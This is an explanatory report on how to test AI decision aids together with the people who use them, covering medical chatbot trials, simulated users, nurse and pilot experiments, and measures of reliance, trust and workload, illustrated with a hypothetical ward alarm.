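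Participants also infer from a bonus which mistakes matter. If each correct decision earns the same amount, missing an emergency costs a participant no more than calling a doctor needlessly. Testers could deduct more for a missed emergency, but participants might then call a doctor more readily than nurses on the ward do. Testers can't reproduce the possibility of a death with any payment scheme, but they can reproduce smaller consequences, such as having to explain a call to a tired doctor over the phone.

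### What ten dental specialists noticed

Participants can often say what is unrealistic about a test if asked. Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, recruited ten dental specialists to test a system that classifies photographs of mouth lesions as cancer, ulcers or injuries. Three had less than two years' experience and three had more than fifteen. The researchers wanted to compare an interface that showed everything at once with one that revealed information in stages. The specialists gave an initial diagnosis before they saw the system's answer.

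The staged interface was meant to reduce overreliance, but the specialists' diagnoses moved slightly further towards the AI's advice when they used it. Ten people are too few to establish such an effect, and Turchi and colleagues make no claim to have done so. They consider the interviews more valuable, because the specialists identified three things that the laboratory design had missed:

- Information about the patient was absent. "We don't actually work this way," one senior clinician told them, and mentioned braces, smoking and age as things to consider.
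- The pace was wrong. The test presented one case after another, but the specialists said they would consult such a system only now and then, for difficult cases.
- The main measure of performance was accuracy. The specialists also cared about how confident they were and how much harm a wrong diagnosis could do.

The unrealistic pace may have affected the result. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that long, uninterrupted runs of decisions encourage people to rely too much on AI, so an experiment run this way can cause some of the overreliance it measures.

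The most practical suggestion is to give clinicians the information they would normally have, even if the AI cannot use it. The ward alarm reads only vital signs, but a nurse also knows that a patient has stopped eating or seems confused. A test that withholds this information cannot show whether the nurse would catch what the alarm misses.

### A trial of medical chatbots with 1,298 people

The randomised trial that Raman and colleagues reanalysed is among the clearest demonstrations of how much users can change a result. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for the trial, published as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions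 that a reasonable person might suspect.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew. Each participant handled one or two scenarios, and each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

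| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | About 47% | No significant difference from people using a model |

The control group's reported odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model, so if a third of the model users succeeded, about 47% of the control group did. People using a model were worse than the control group at working out what was wrong, and no better at deciding what to do. Across all four groups, 43.0% of responses gave the best action, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

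In the transcripts, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7%, 67.0% and 73.2% of conversations, well below their scores with the full scenarios. Users then left many of these conditions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestion.

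Bean and colleagues also read 30 transcripts closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one withheld a symptom to test the model. The models also made mistakes, such as recommending both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

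Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. According to a Reuters story carried in Newsmax's *Study* (2026), one participant with symptoms of bleeding around the brain described the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised going to hospital. Another described a "terrible" headache, and the model suggested lying down in a dark room. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each problem is, but they show that both the users and the models contributed to the errors.

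The models' exam scores did not predict how poorly their users would do. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for choosing the action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users scored below 20%. A model's exam score on a topic was also largely unrelated to how well its users did on that topic, so a tester could not have corrected for the gap by subtracting a fixed amount.

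The trial is a limited guide to how well current chatbots help people who are ill. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* said that the company had phased out the tested model and that current ones answer health questions much better. The participants were also not ill. They received £2.25 each to imagine somebody else's symptoms, and people may describe their own symptoms more fully, or less clearly if they are frightened.

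Newer models do well in automated tests. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested ten models in 1,200 simulated patient conversations each. The best four, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, passed at least 75% of the checks on triage (judging how urgently a patient needs care). But in 2024, better performance by the model alone did not help people, so these results cannot settle whether people now benefit.

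Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied real users of a newer system in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. In Google's health app, 802 US adults had 866 conversations, either with an AI agent that led them through preparing for a medical appointment or with a chatbot that had few instructions. The agent did better, and its replies fitted the patient's health context 98.9% of the time. This is encouraging because the agent asked for information that Bean's participants often failed to volunteer. However, both groups used the same underlying model and no group went without AI, so the study cannot show whether the AI was better than an internet search. Bean's team plans to repeat its study in other countries and languages, and over time.

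### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

Recruiting 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model play the user. Bean and colleagues also tried this, running 300 conversations in which one model played a patient consulting another model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the best action 57.3% of the time, considerably better than people did. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best action or none did.

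The simulation was also poor at showing which scenarios were hardest, which it could have done even if its scores were always too high. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher at choosing the action, and no higher at naming conditions. These estimates are rough, with only ten scenarios per model, and the researchers added the comparison after registering their plan for the trial.

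Later work found similar faults with more simulators. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. They scored resemblance to people from 0 to 100, based on behaviour, task results and ratings of the service. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at once, and rarely complained when the AI agent made a mistake. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers.

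*Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users overestimated success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on the hardest. Testers therefore can't correct for this optimism by subtracting a fixed amount. Giving each simulated user a different personality doesn't guarantee realistic variety. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) compared how cognitive differences relate to behaviour in people and in personas played by three recent models. All three models reproduced the link between cognitive differences and checking official hygiene records before choosing a restaurant. None reproduced the link with asking friends or family about a medicine, and all three showed a link with checking a video's sources that was not found in people.

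Other evidence supports simulation. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found, using 909 conversations in mathematics tutoring and document writing, that simulated users' ratings correlated at 0.7 with human ratings when the simulators received a profile of each user's background and style. Training simulators on real conversations also helps. In *ChatBench* (2025), an untrained simulator greatly overestimated how well people would do with AI help because it could not reproduce their mistakes. After training on conversations about 237 questions, it came much closer to people's actual results on 159 others.

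Developers can also correct a known fault directly. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated patients created to train a medical model. Their first messages contain minimal, partial or full information, in proportions based on 10,965 real conversations. A tester could use the same method to stop simulated patients from revealing all their information at once.

Two human evaluators rated the realism of the simulated patients in *VeriSim* (2026) at about 4 out of 5 on average. The conversations therefore seemed plausible, but the simulated patients may still succeed far more often than real ones.

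Simulated users are most useful for finding faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) used them to test three health chatbots, for hearing problems in South Africa, diabetes in Kenya and a respiratory programme in India. The tests showed that the chatbots could correctly recognise an emergency and then back down later in the conversation. The developers fixed the faults before releasing the revised safety features or expanding services already in use. One conversation is enough to prove that a fault exists, even if the simulated user is not typical. Finding no faults is much weaker evidence that none exist, since real people may do things that no simulated user tried.

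A hospital could therefore use simulated users to find faults and choose between versions of a chatbot, but it should not use their success rate to estimate how often its patients would succeed. These studies also concern people who type messages to an AI system. A nurse who glances at a percentage between other tasks would probably be harder to simulate convincingly.

### Assuming that a person will correct the machine

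Militaries face the same problem with higher stakes. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a session at a conference in Seoul on responsible military AI. David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, said there that many systems rely on a person to step in and fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally don't check effectively whether the person will do so. They also often ignore the possibility that the person will overrule the machine when it is right. This is expert opinion, not a count of test programmes, but catching and fixing the machine's errors demands a lot of a person.

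Suppose a system identifies vehicles correctly in 95 of 100 cases. If the operator corrects 2 of its 5 mistakes but wrongly overrules it in 2 of the other 95 cases, the total is still 95. In general, if the system is right with probability a, the operator improves accuracy only if

(1 − a) × c > a × s

where c is the share of the system's mistakes that the operator corrects and s is the share of its correct answers that the operator spoils. When a is 0.95, c has to be more than 19 times s. The more accurate the system, the more discriminating the operator has to be just to avoid making things worse.

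Helmer and colleagues compare two hypothetical systems, one that is right 95% of the time but hard to correct and one that is right 90% of the time but easier to work with. If, in 100 cases, operators correct 7 of the second system's 10 mistakes and spoil 1 of its 90 correct answers, they reach 96%, which beats the first system's 95%. A buyer who saw only the AI-only scores would wrongly choose the first system.

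Testers seldom check the assumption, partly because testing an AI system takes many cases and people can work through only a few. Helmer and colleagues expect most systems to be tested with tens of participants at best. If 30 operators each judge 10 cases from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they will encounter about 15 mistakes in total. If they correct 12 of the 15, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. Testers can plant extra mistakes to get a better estimate, but this may make operators unusually alert.

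### When more realism makes a result harder to interpret

Planted mistakes are one example of a wider trade-off between control and realism. In a laboratory, every nurse can see the same 40 charts, so if half the nurses get a red warning and half a grey one, a difference in their decisions probably comes from the colour. On a real ward, each nurse has different patients, so a difference could have many causes. Testers usually need control to find out why something happens, but they need realism to find out whether it will happen on the ward.

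Realism can also make answers harder to score. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reported that OpenAI's health chatbot underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. The chatbot had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 published cases to six other models in several formats. A doctor checked that rewriting the cases in a patient's words did not change their content.

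| Format | Answers within the accepted range, all 60 cases | Urgency underestimated, 4 clear emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam format, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's words, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's words, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

Every "underestimate" among the free answers was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day, although this format, the most realistic one, seemed to produce the most dangerous advice. The AI graders had to fit each answer onto the original scale, and they scored these recommendations as "within 24–48 hours" rather than "emergency department now". Also, 60% of the free answers made more urgent care depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. The patient could have replied in a real conversation, but this test ended after one message.

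The percentages for emergencies come from only four cases, and in the same team's earlier experiment with an asthma case, three models appeared to do much better when they could answer freely. The effect of format therefore varies with the case and the model. Making one part of a test realistic while leaving another artificial can create a new problem. Here, it encouraged the model to hold a conversation, which the test did not allow. It makes sense to change one element at a time and report the effect on the score.

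### How realistic a test to run

Testers can start with cheap, safe methods and move towards real use as the evidence improves. For the ward alarm, the main choices are:

| Method | What happens | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk review | Specialists and a few nurses examine the design, instructions and existing evidence | Confusing displays, missing information, claims that go beyond the evidence | How anyone will behave |
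| Simulated users | AI systems play nurses who receive alerts | That a particular fault is possible | How often real nurses would run into it |
| Laboratory users | Nurses work through set cases in a quiet room | Whether they understand the percentage, and which design works better | The effects of interruptions, tiredness and months of false alarms |
| Full simulator | A whole team handles staged emergencies with the usual equipment and competing work | Whether help arrives in time, even in emergencies too rare to wait for | How often those emergencies occur, and what habits develop over months |
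| Silent trial | The alarm runs on current patients' data, but staff don't see its output | Its accuracy on this hospital's data, including late and missing readings, and the number of alerts per shift | What nurses do with an alert |
| Supervised use | Nurses use the alarm on real patients while the existing checks continue | Whether it fits into the work, and whether nurses act on it | Rare harms, and what happens once the extra checks stop |

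Methods lower in the table are more realistic in some ways but not all. A silent trial has real patients but no users, and the reverse is true of a full simulator. A hospital should ideally use both before supervised use, because an alarm can be accurate on live data and still confuse nurses, or work well in a simulator and then fail when blood results arrive late.

How far down the table a hospital has to go depends on the claim it wants to support. A silent trial is enough to show that the alarm predicts emergency calls, since this doesn't involve nurses' decisions. Showing that nurses call a doctor sooner with the alarm requires at least a simulator in which they have competing work. Helmer and colleagues add a practical reason to involve users early: militaries traditionally test people and systems together late in development, when changes are difficult.

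Few hospitals can afford a full simulator for every product. A hospital can instead run a cheaper drill in an empty bay during a real night shift, with extra staff covering the patients, an actor in the bed and the alarm on its usual screen. Testing ten nurses drawn at random from the rota would give only a rough estimate of how often alerts lead to action, but the hospital would probably still learn more about its own ward than it would from 300 crowd workers judging charts at home.

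## Measuring what people decide when the AI is right and when it is wrong

How well nurses do with the alarm depends not only on how often each is right alone, but also on whether they make mistakes on the same cases and on what the nurses do when they disagree with the alarm. Testers who measure the nurses and the alarm separately therefore can't assume that together they will do at least as well as the better of the two.

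Suppose nurses judge 800 of 1,000 test charts correctly without help, and the alarm gets 900 right. If both are right on only 700 charts, the smallest possible overlap, then at least one of them is right on every chart. Nurses using the alarm would then score 1,000 if they always knew when to follow it and 700 if they always chose wrongly. If both are right on 800 charts, the possible scores range only from 800 to 900. The two totals don't show how large the overlap is or where in the range real nurses would score. Even these limits are not firm, because an odd-looking percentage from the alarm may prompt a nurse to look again and correct a mistake that both had made.

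### The minimum set of measurements

A test needs scores for people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI, each reported separately for cases where the AI's output was good, middling or badly wrong. The scores for people alone need this split too, even though those people never see the output, because cases the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people. Testers need to know how many mistakes people would have made without the AI.

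In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured what doctors decided when an AI assistant was right and when it was wrong. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with patients played by an AI system. In 140 of them, a diagnostic assistant listened and displayed its suggestions. In the other 120, it produced suggestions that the doctor never saw.

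| The assistant's main suggestion | Doctors who saw it and gave the same diagnosis first | Doctors who did not see it and gave the same diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong suggestion made the same mistake 57% of the time, compared with 40% of the time for doctors who had not seen it. The assistant may therefore account for only about 17 percentage points, and even that difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval after adjustment runs from −3 to 37. A tester who looked only at doctors using the assistant might blame it for the full 57%. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, as one would expect if the doctors could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

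The assistant still helped overall. The share of consultations in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis among up to three rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. This probably flatters the assistant, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up. (Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is among the authors' affiliations.)

Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 points on the easiest. They call this analysis exploratory, and caution is warranted because they ranked each case's difficulty by how the unassisted doctors did on it in the same experiment. If those doctors got a case wrong through bad luck, it would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would then seem to do better on it even if the assistant did not help. Testers can avoid this by using a separate group of people to grade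 difficulty.

Without a condition in which people work unaided, even a large difference in accuracy is hard to interpret. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The 60-point drop among inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If they would have scored 70% unaided on both kinds of case, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 points, but if they would have scored 40%, the reduction was only about 20 points.

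Comparing aided with unaided people matters even more when a decision has no right answer to score. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested an aid for choosing where to divert in an emergency, using 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The aid ranked airports with a hand-tuned formula, not machine learning, but the formula was complex enough that pilots could not easily see why one airport came first. Eight pilots received only the aid's recommendations, eight had a baseline version with no AI support, and the other 16 had two further versions.

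In one scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea and the aid recommended Casablanca. All eight pilots given only recommendations chose it, but so did seven of the eight baseline pilots, who had no AI, so the agreement is little evidence of reliance on the aid. In another scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the aid recommended Hanover without accounting for the other flights diverting there. Six of the eight pilots given only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI. The groups are small, and the relative risk of 6 has a confidence interval from 0.9 to 39, but the comparison separates the aid's influence from what pilots would have done anyway.

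### The Ohio State experiment

In 2020, a laboratory whose members include Ohio State University engineers Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods developed Joint Activity Testing, a method built around this split. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) defines joint activity as work in which more than one agent, human or machine, contributes to a task. Testers give people increasingly difficult cases in which the AI's performance ranges from good to bad, and measure how people's performance changes. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of several approaches, calls the method promising but not yet definitive.

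Most of the laboratory's projects had 20 to 30 participants. Its largest, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in June 2025, had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. As Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains, participants imagined that they were monitoring patients remotely. Each worked through ten historical intensive care cases, with a display of vital signs, laboratory results and basic facts about the patient, under four conditions:

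- no AI help
- a percentage predicting how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the percentage and the annotations

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Higher concern for patients who had an emergency and lower concern for the others counted as better judgment.

According to AI Frontiers, judgment was 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the percentage made no significant difference. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. The annotations sometimes pointed to data that contradicted a bad prediction, but the percentage appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo said that its effect "swept everything else away". Participants did not reliably recognise when the AI's predictions were wrong.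 Follow-up analyses suggested that they were not being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI.

A loss of 120% sounds impossible, so it is important to know what the percentage means. According to the chart's caption in AI Frontiers, it compares the shift in participants' concern with their unaided ability to tell emergency patients from the rest. In symbols,

change in judgment = (change in concern, in the right direction) / (unaided concern for emergencies − unaided concern for non-emergencies)

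Suppose, as a made-up example, that unaided participants rate emergency patients 7 on average and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. If a misleadingly low percentage brings the rating for an emergency patient down from 7 to 4, the loss is 3 out of 3, or 100%. Participants are then no more concerned about an emergency patient than they would be about another patient without the aid. A loss of 120% would bring the rating down to 3.4, below the unaided average for other patients. The loss measures the drop in the rating relative to the gap, not the share of patients whom participants misjudged.

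The percentage also depends on how well people did without the AI. A 3-point fall would be a loss of 150% for a group whose unaided gap was 2 points, but 60% for a group whose gap was 5. The participants were mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. If they were poor at telling the patients apart unaided, both the gains and the losses would look larger than among experienced staff. The analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, but it included only 12 licensed nurses, too few to show how much better the results would be among qualified staff.

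Concern is a reasonable thing to measure. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on four hospital units rated their worry about patients over 31,159 patient-shifts, and the ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. But those nurses could see and talk to their patients, while the Ohio State participants had only a display. A rating of 8 also doesn't show whether the nurse would have called a doctor. The Ohio State experiment is strong evidence that a bad prediction can overwhelm people's own judgment, but weaker evidence of how often this would harm patients on a real ward.

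### What an average hides

Because the gains and losses are in the same unit, they can be averaged. Take the midpoints, a gain of 60% when the prediction is right and a loss of 108% when it is wrong. If *p* is the share of predictions that are right, then

mean change = 60p − 108(1 − p)

| Predictions that are right | Mean change in judgment | Cases per 1,000 judged far worse than without AI |
|---|---|---|
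| 99% | +58% | 10 |
| 95% | +52% | 50 |
| 90% | +43% | 100 |
| 80% | +26% | 200 |
| 64% | About 0 | 360 |
| 50% | −24% | 500 |

An aid that is right 95% of the time improves average judgment by about 52%, but in the 5% of cases where it is wrong, people do far worse than they would have done without it. The average improvement doesn't fall to zero until about 36% of predictions are wrong. A hospital that looked only at the average could therefore approve an aid that badly misled its nurses for one patient in five.

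This calculation assumes that every prediction is either very good or very misleading. Many real predictions fall in between and would presumably have smaller effects, so the figures of 52% and 64% do not describe any actual ward. The calculation also assumes that people respond to a wrong prediction in the same way however rare it is. They may well be less prepared for a mistake from an aid that has been right for months. If so, a more accurate aid would do more damage each time it failed.

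Averages are particularly misleading when the mistakes fall on the same kind of patient. Suppose slow declines make up 5% of cases, and the aid gets all of them wrong and every other case right. Patients in slow decline lose 108% while everyone else gains 60%. Improving the aid's predictions for the other 95% would raise the average without helping them. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) gives the researchers' two minimum requirements for evaluating AI in safety-critical settings: testing people and AI together, and testing them across the full range from strong to weak AI performance. An average over a realistic mix of cases would meet only the first requirement.

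### Measuring reliance

The Ohio State results show how far judgment moved, but testers often also want to know how a person responded to a particular piece of advice. To find out, they ask for a first judgment without the AI, show its output, and then ask for a final decision. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor design. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for it in 2023, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, set out as follows:

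relative AI reliance = (cases where the first judgment was wrong, the advice was right and the person switched to it) / (all cases where the first judgment was wrong and the advice was right)

relative self-reliance = (cases where the first judgment was right, the advice was wrong and the person kept to the first judgment) / (all cases where the first judgment was right and the advice was wrong)

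Return to the 1,000 charts, of which nurses judge 800 correctly at first and the alarm 900. Suppose the results are these:

| First judgment | Alarm | Charts | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 750 | 750 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 90 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 50 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 90 out of 150, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If nurses keep their first judgment whenever the alarm agrees with it, as they do here, the two measures determine joint performance:

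charts right together = 750 + (0.60 × 150) + (0.40 × 50) = 860

The nurses therefore do better with the alarm than without it, but worse than the alarm alone. Testers need both measures, because a nurse who always ignores the alarm has a relative self-reliance of 100%, and one who always follows it has a relative AI reliance of 100%.

Simpler measures count coincidental agreement as reliance. The nurses' final decisions match the alarm's on 920 charts, but on 800 of those the nurses had made the same decision before seeing the alarm. An older approach counts any wrong final decision that matches wrong advice as overreliance. That gives 80 cases out of 100 here, although in 50 of them the nurse had already made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed used the older approach.

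The ward alarm displays a percentage, so a nurse can also follow it partway. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure for such cases called weight of advice, which is how far people shift their answer towards the AI's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a nurse first puts the risk at 10%, sees the alarm's estimate of 50% and settles on 30%, the weight given to the alarm's estimate is 0.5, because the nurse moved halfway towards it. The measure is undefined when the nurse's first estimate equals the alarm's, and it doesn't show whether the nurse was wise to change the estimate.

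Researchers sometimes combine people's responses to right and wrong advice into a single score, which can hide a failure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The score rose because participants followed right advice more often. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The single score would have misled a buyer who hoped explanations would help staff catch the AI's mistakes.

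In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues similarly found that no style of explanation improved any form of reliance. Explanations that included examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

### Relying too much or too little

On the 1,000 charts, the nurses did worse than the alarm alone, so perhaps they rely on it too little. But they followed it on 30 of the 50 charts where they had been right and it was wrong, so perhaps they rely on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that such apparent contradictions arise because the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, combines two problems. People may misjudge how often the AI is right in general, or they may fail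 to notice which outputs are doubtful.

One framework defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. It then compares real people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and weighs it perfectly. This is fairer than judging decisions in hindsight, because even an ideal decision-maker will sometimes follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

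In the example, the nurses and the alarm disagree on 200 charts, and the alarm is right on 150 of them. Suppose 50 of the 200 contain visibly out-of-date readings. The alarm is right on 10 of those 50 and the nurses on 40, while the alarm is right on 140 of the other 150. If all mistakes are equally serious, an ideal nurse would follow the alarm on the 150 and ignore it on the 50, making 180 correct decisions on these charts and 930 across all charts. Ideal reliance is therefore following the alarm in 75% of disagreements. The nurses actually followed it in 120 of the 200, or 60%, so on this definition they rely on it too little.

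An ideal nurse who could follow the alarm only 120 times would do so on charts without stale readings and score 904 on average. The real nurses scored 860, which is 70 charts fewer than an ideal nurse with no such limit. They lost 26 of those charts by following the alarm too rarely and 44 by following it on the wrong charts. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss, and divide each by the largest possible gain from combining person and AI over using the better of the two alone (here, 30 charts).

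The two problems need different remedies. Telling nurses how accurate the alarm is might correct the first, and displaying the age of each reading might correct the second. Warning them to trust the alarm less could easily make things worse, even though the 30 mistaken switches might suggest that remedy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments this way and found sources of loss that were missing from the original interpretations. The method requires enough cases to estimate what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, and a hospital would have to give a missed emergency more weight than a needless call.

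### Trust questionnaires and satisfaction

Asking people whether they trust an aid is much easier than recording what they do with it. But Raees and Papangelis emphasise that trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. A nurse may distrust an alarm but still follow it because there is no time to check, or trust it but fail to look at it.

People's reported trust in an AI system is related to how they act on its advice, but not closely enough for one measure to replace the other. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), answers to a questionnaire about trust and reliance had a correlation of 0.425 with how often people followed the AI's recommendations, and so accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would have shown only that people who report more trust follow more recommendations, not whether those recommendations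 were right. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report lower reliance, so a falling trust score could mean that people are working more carefully.

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested a checklist that the US intelligence community helped develop for designing trustworthy AI. They built two aids, one for matching faces at security checkpoints and one for summarising documents for intelligence reports. Each had a version that met the checklist's nine criteria well and a version that met them poorly. Among 177 subject matter experts, trust was closely related to the checklist ratings, but the researchers warn that a higher rating may not mean better performance by the person and the AI together. They also cite a case from the Iraq war that greater trust would not have prevented, in which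 the Patriot missile system mistook allied jets for enemy aircraft and its operators approved the attacks, killing American and British pilots.

Satisfaction is an even weaker measure of performance. The 13 doctors in the diagnostic experiment rated their satisfaction with the assistant at 4.46 out of 5, although they had repeated its mistake in 29 of the 51 consultations where it was wrong. People can also be mistaken about whether an aid helps them. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by the evaluator METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster.

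| Measure | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | A person's attitude to the aid | People may trust an aid that is often wrong |
| Satisfaction rating | Whether people like using it | A pleasant aid may slow them down or mislead them |
| Agreement with the AI | How often the final decision matches the output | It includes decisions the person would have made anyway |
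| Relative AI reliance | How often people correct a mistake by following right advice | Blind obedience gives a perfect score |
| Relative self-reliance | How often people keep a right judgment against wrong advice | Ignoring the aid gives a perfect score |

Questionnaires are still worth using because staff who dislike an aid may stop using it, and their complaints can reveal faults that no score would. In the flight simulator, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the aid took into account, such as whether the time to an airport included the approach. This feedback is more useful to a designer than an average trust score.

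### Measuring at several levels

A final decision can be right even though the person barely coped, just as a skilled crew can keep a badly designed plant safe. O'Hara and Wachtel therefore trace a chain from what operators perceive and think, through the tasks they perform, to the state of the plant, and recommend measuring at several points along it:

| Level | In a control room | With the ward alarm |
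|---|---|---|
| System outcome | Margins for critical safety functions, breaches of the plant's technical limits | How soon a deteriorating patient gets treatment |
| Task performance | Time taken, errors | When the nurse calls a doctor, and how many calls are needless |
| Situation awareness | Whether operators assess the state of the plant correctly | Whether the nurse can say which patients are getting worse, and why |
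| Workload | Operators' own ratings | Nurses' ratings, and how late the medication round runs |

The lower levels help explain the upper ones. Suppose the alarm shows 2% for a patient who is in danger, and help still arrives in time. This may have happened because the nurse noticed the patient's breathing, which is encouraging, or because a visiting relative fetched the doctor while the nurse was unaware of any problem, which is luck. A record of treatment times would look the same in both cases.

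Evaluators should also split each level by how good the AI's output was. An alarm might save a nurse ten minutes on an ordinary shift but add half an hour of work on a shift when it is wrong, which could be when the nurse has the least time. A lighter workload isn't always an improvement, since O'Hara and Wachtel note that operators usually perform best at a moderate workload and get bored with too little. They also warn against taking only one measurement of something that changes over time. A single workload rating at the end of a shift could easily miss twenty minutes of overload.

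Decision time, for example, needs this context. In the flight simulator, pilots given only recommendations decided about 85 seconds faster than pilots without AI after an engine failure, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. They were no faster in the medical emergency, where pilots without AI simply checked the nearest airport, while those with recommendations had to spend time verifying them.

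### When measuring changes what people do

Some of these measurements affect the behaviour they record. O'Hara and Wachtel give the example of questions that testers ask during a scenario to find out how well operators understand the situation. A question about coolant pressure may prompt an operator to check a gauge they would otherwise not have read. On the ward, asking a nurse "Which of your patients worries you most?" is also a useful reminder to think about those patients. The Ohio State experiment required a rating for every patient, so it could not show whether a busy nurse would have looked at a given patient without being asked.

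In Zhang and colleagues' airport closure scenario, asking pilots whether they had thought about traffic would have ruined the test by prompting them to consider it. The researchers instead asked pilots to think aloud and noted whether they mentioned traffic unprompted. Thinking aloud may also change how people decide, but it doesn't point them towards the answer. Testers can interfere less by using screen recordings and time stamps, and by saving their questions until the scenario is over, though by then people may have forgotten what they knew at the time.

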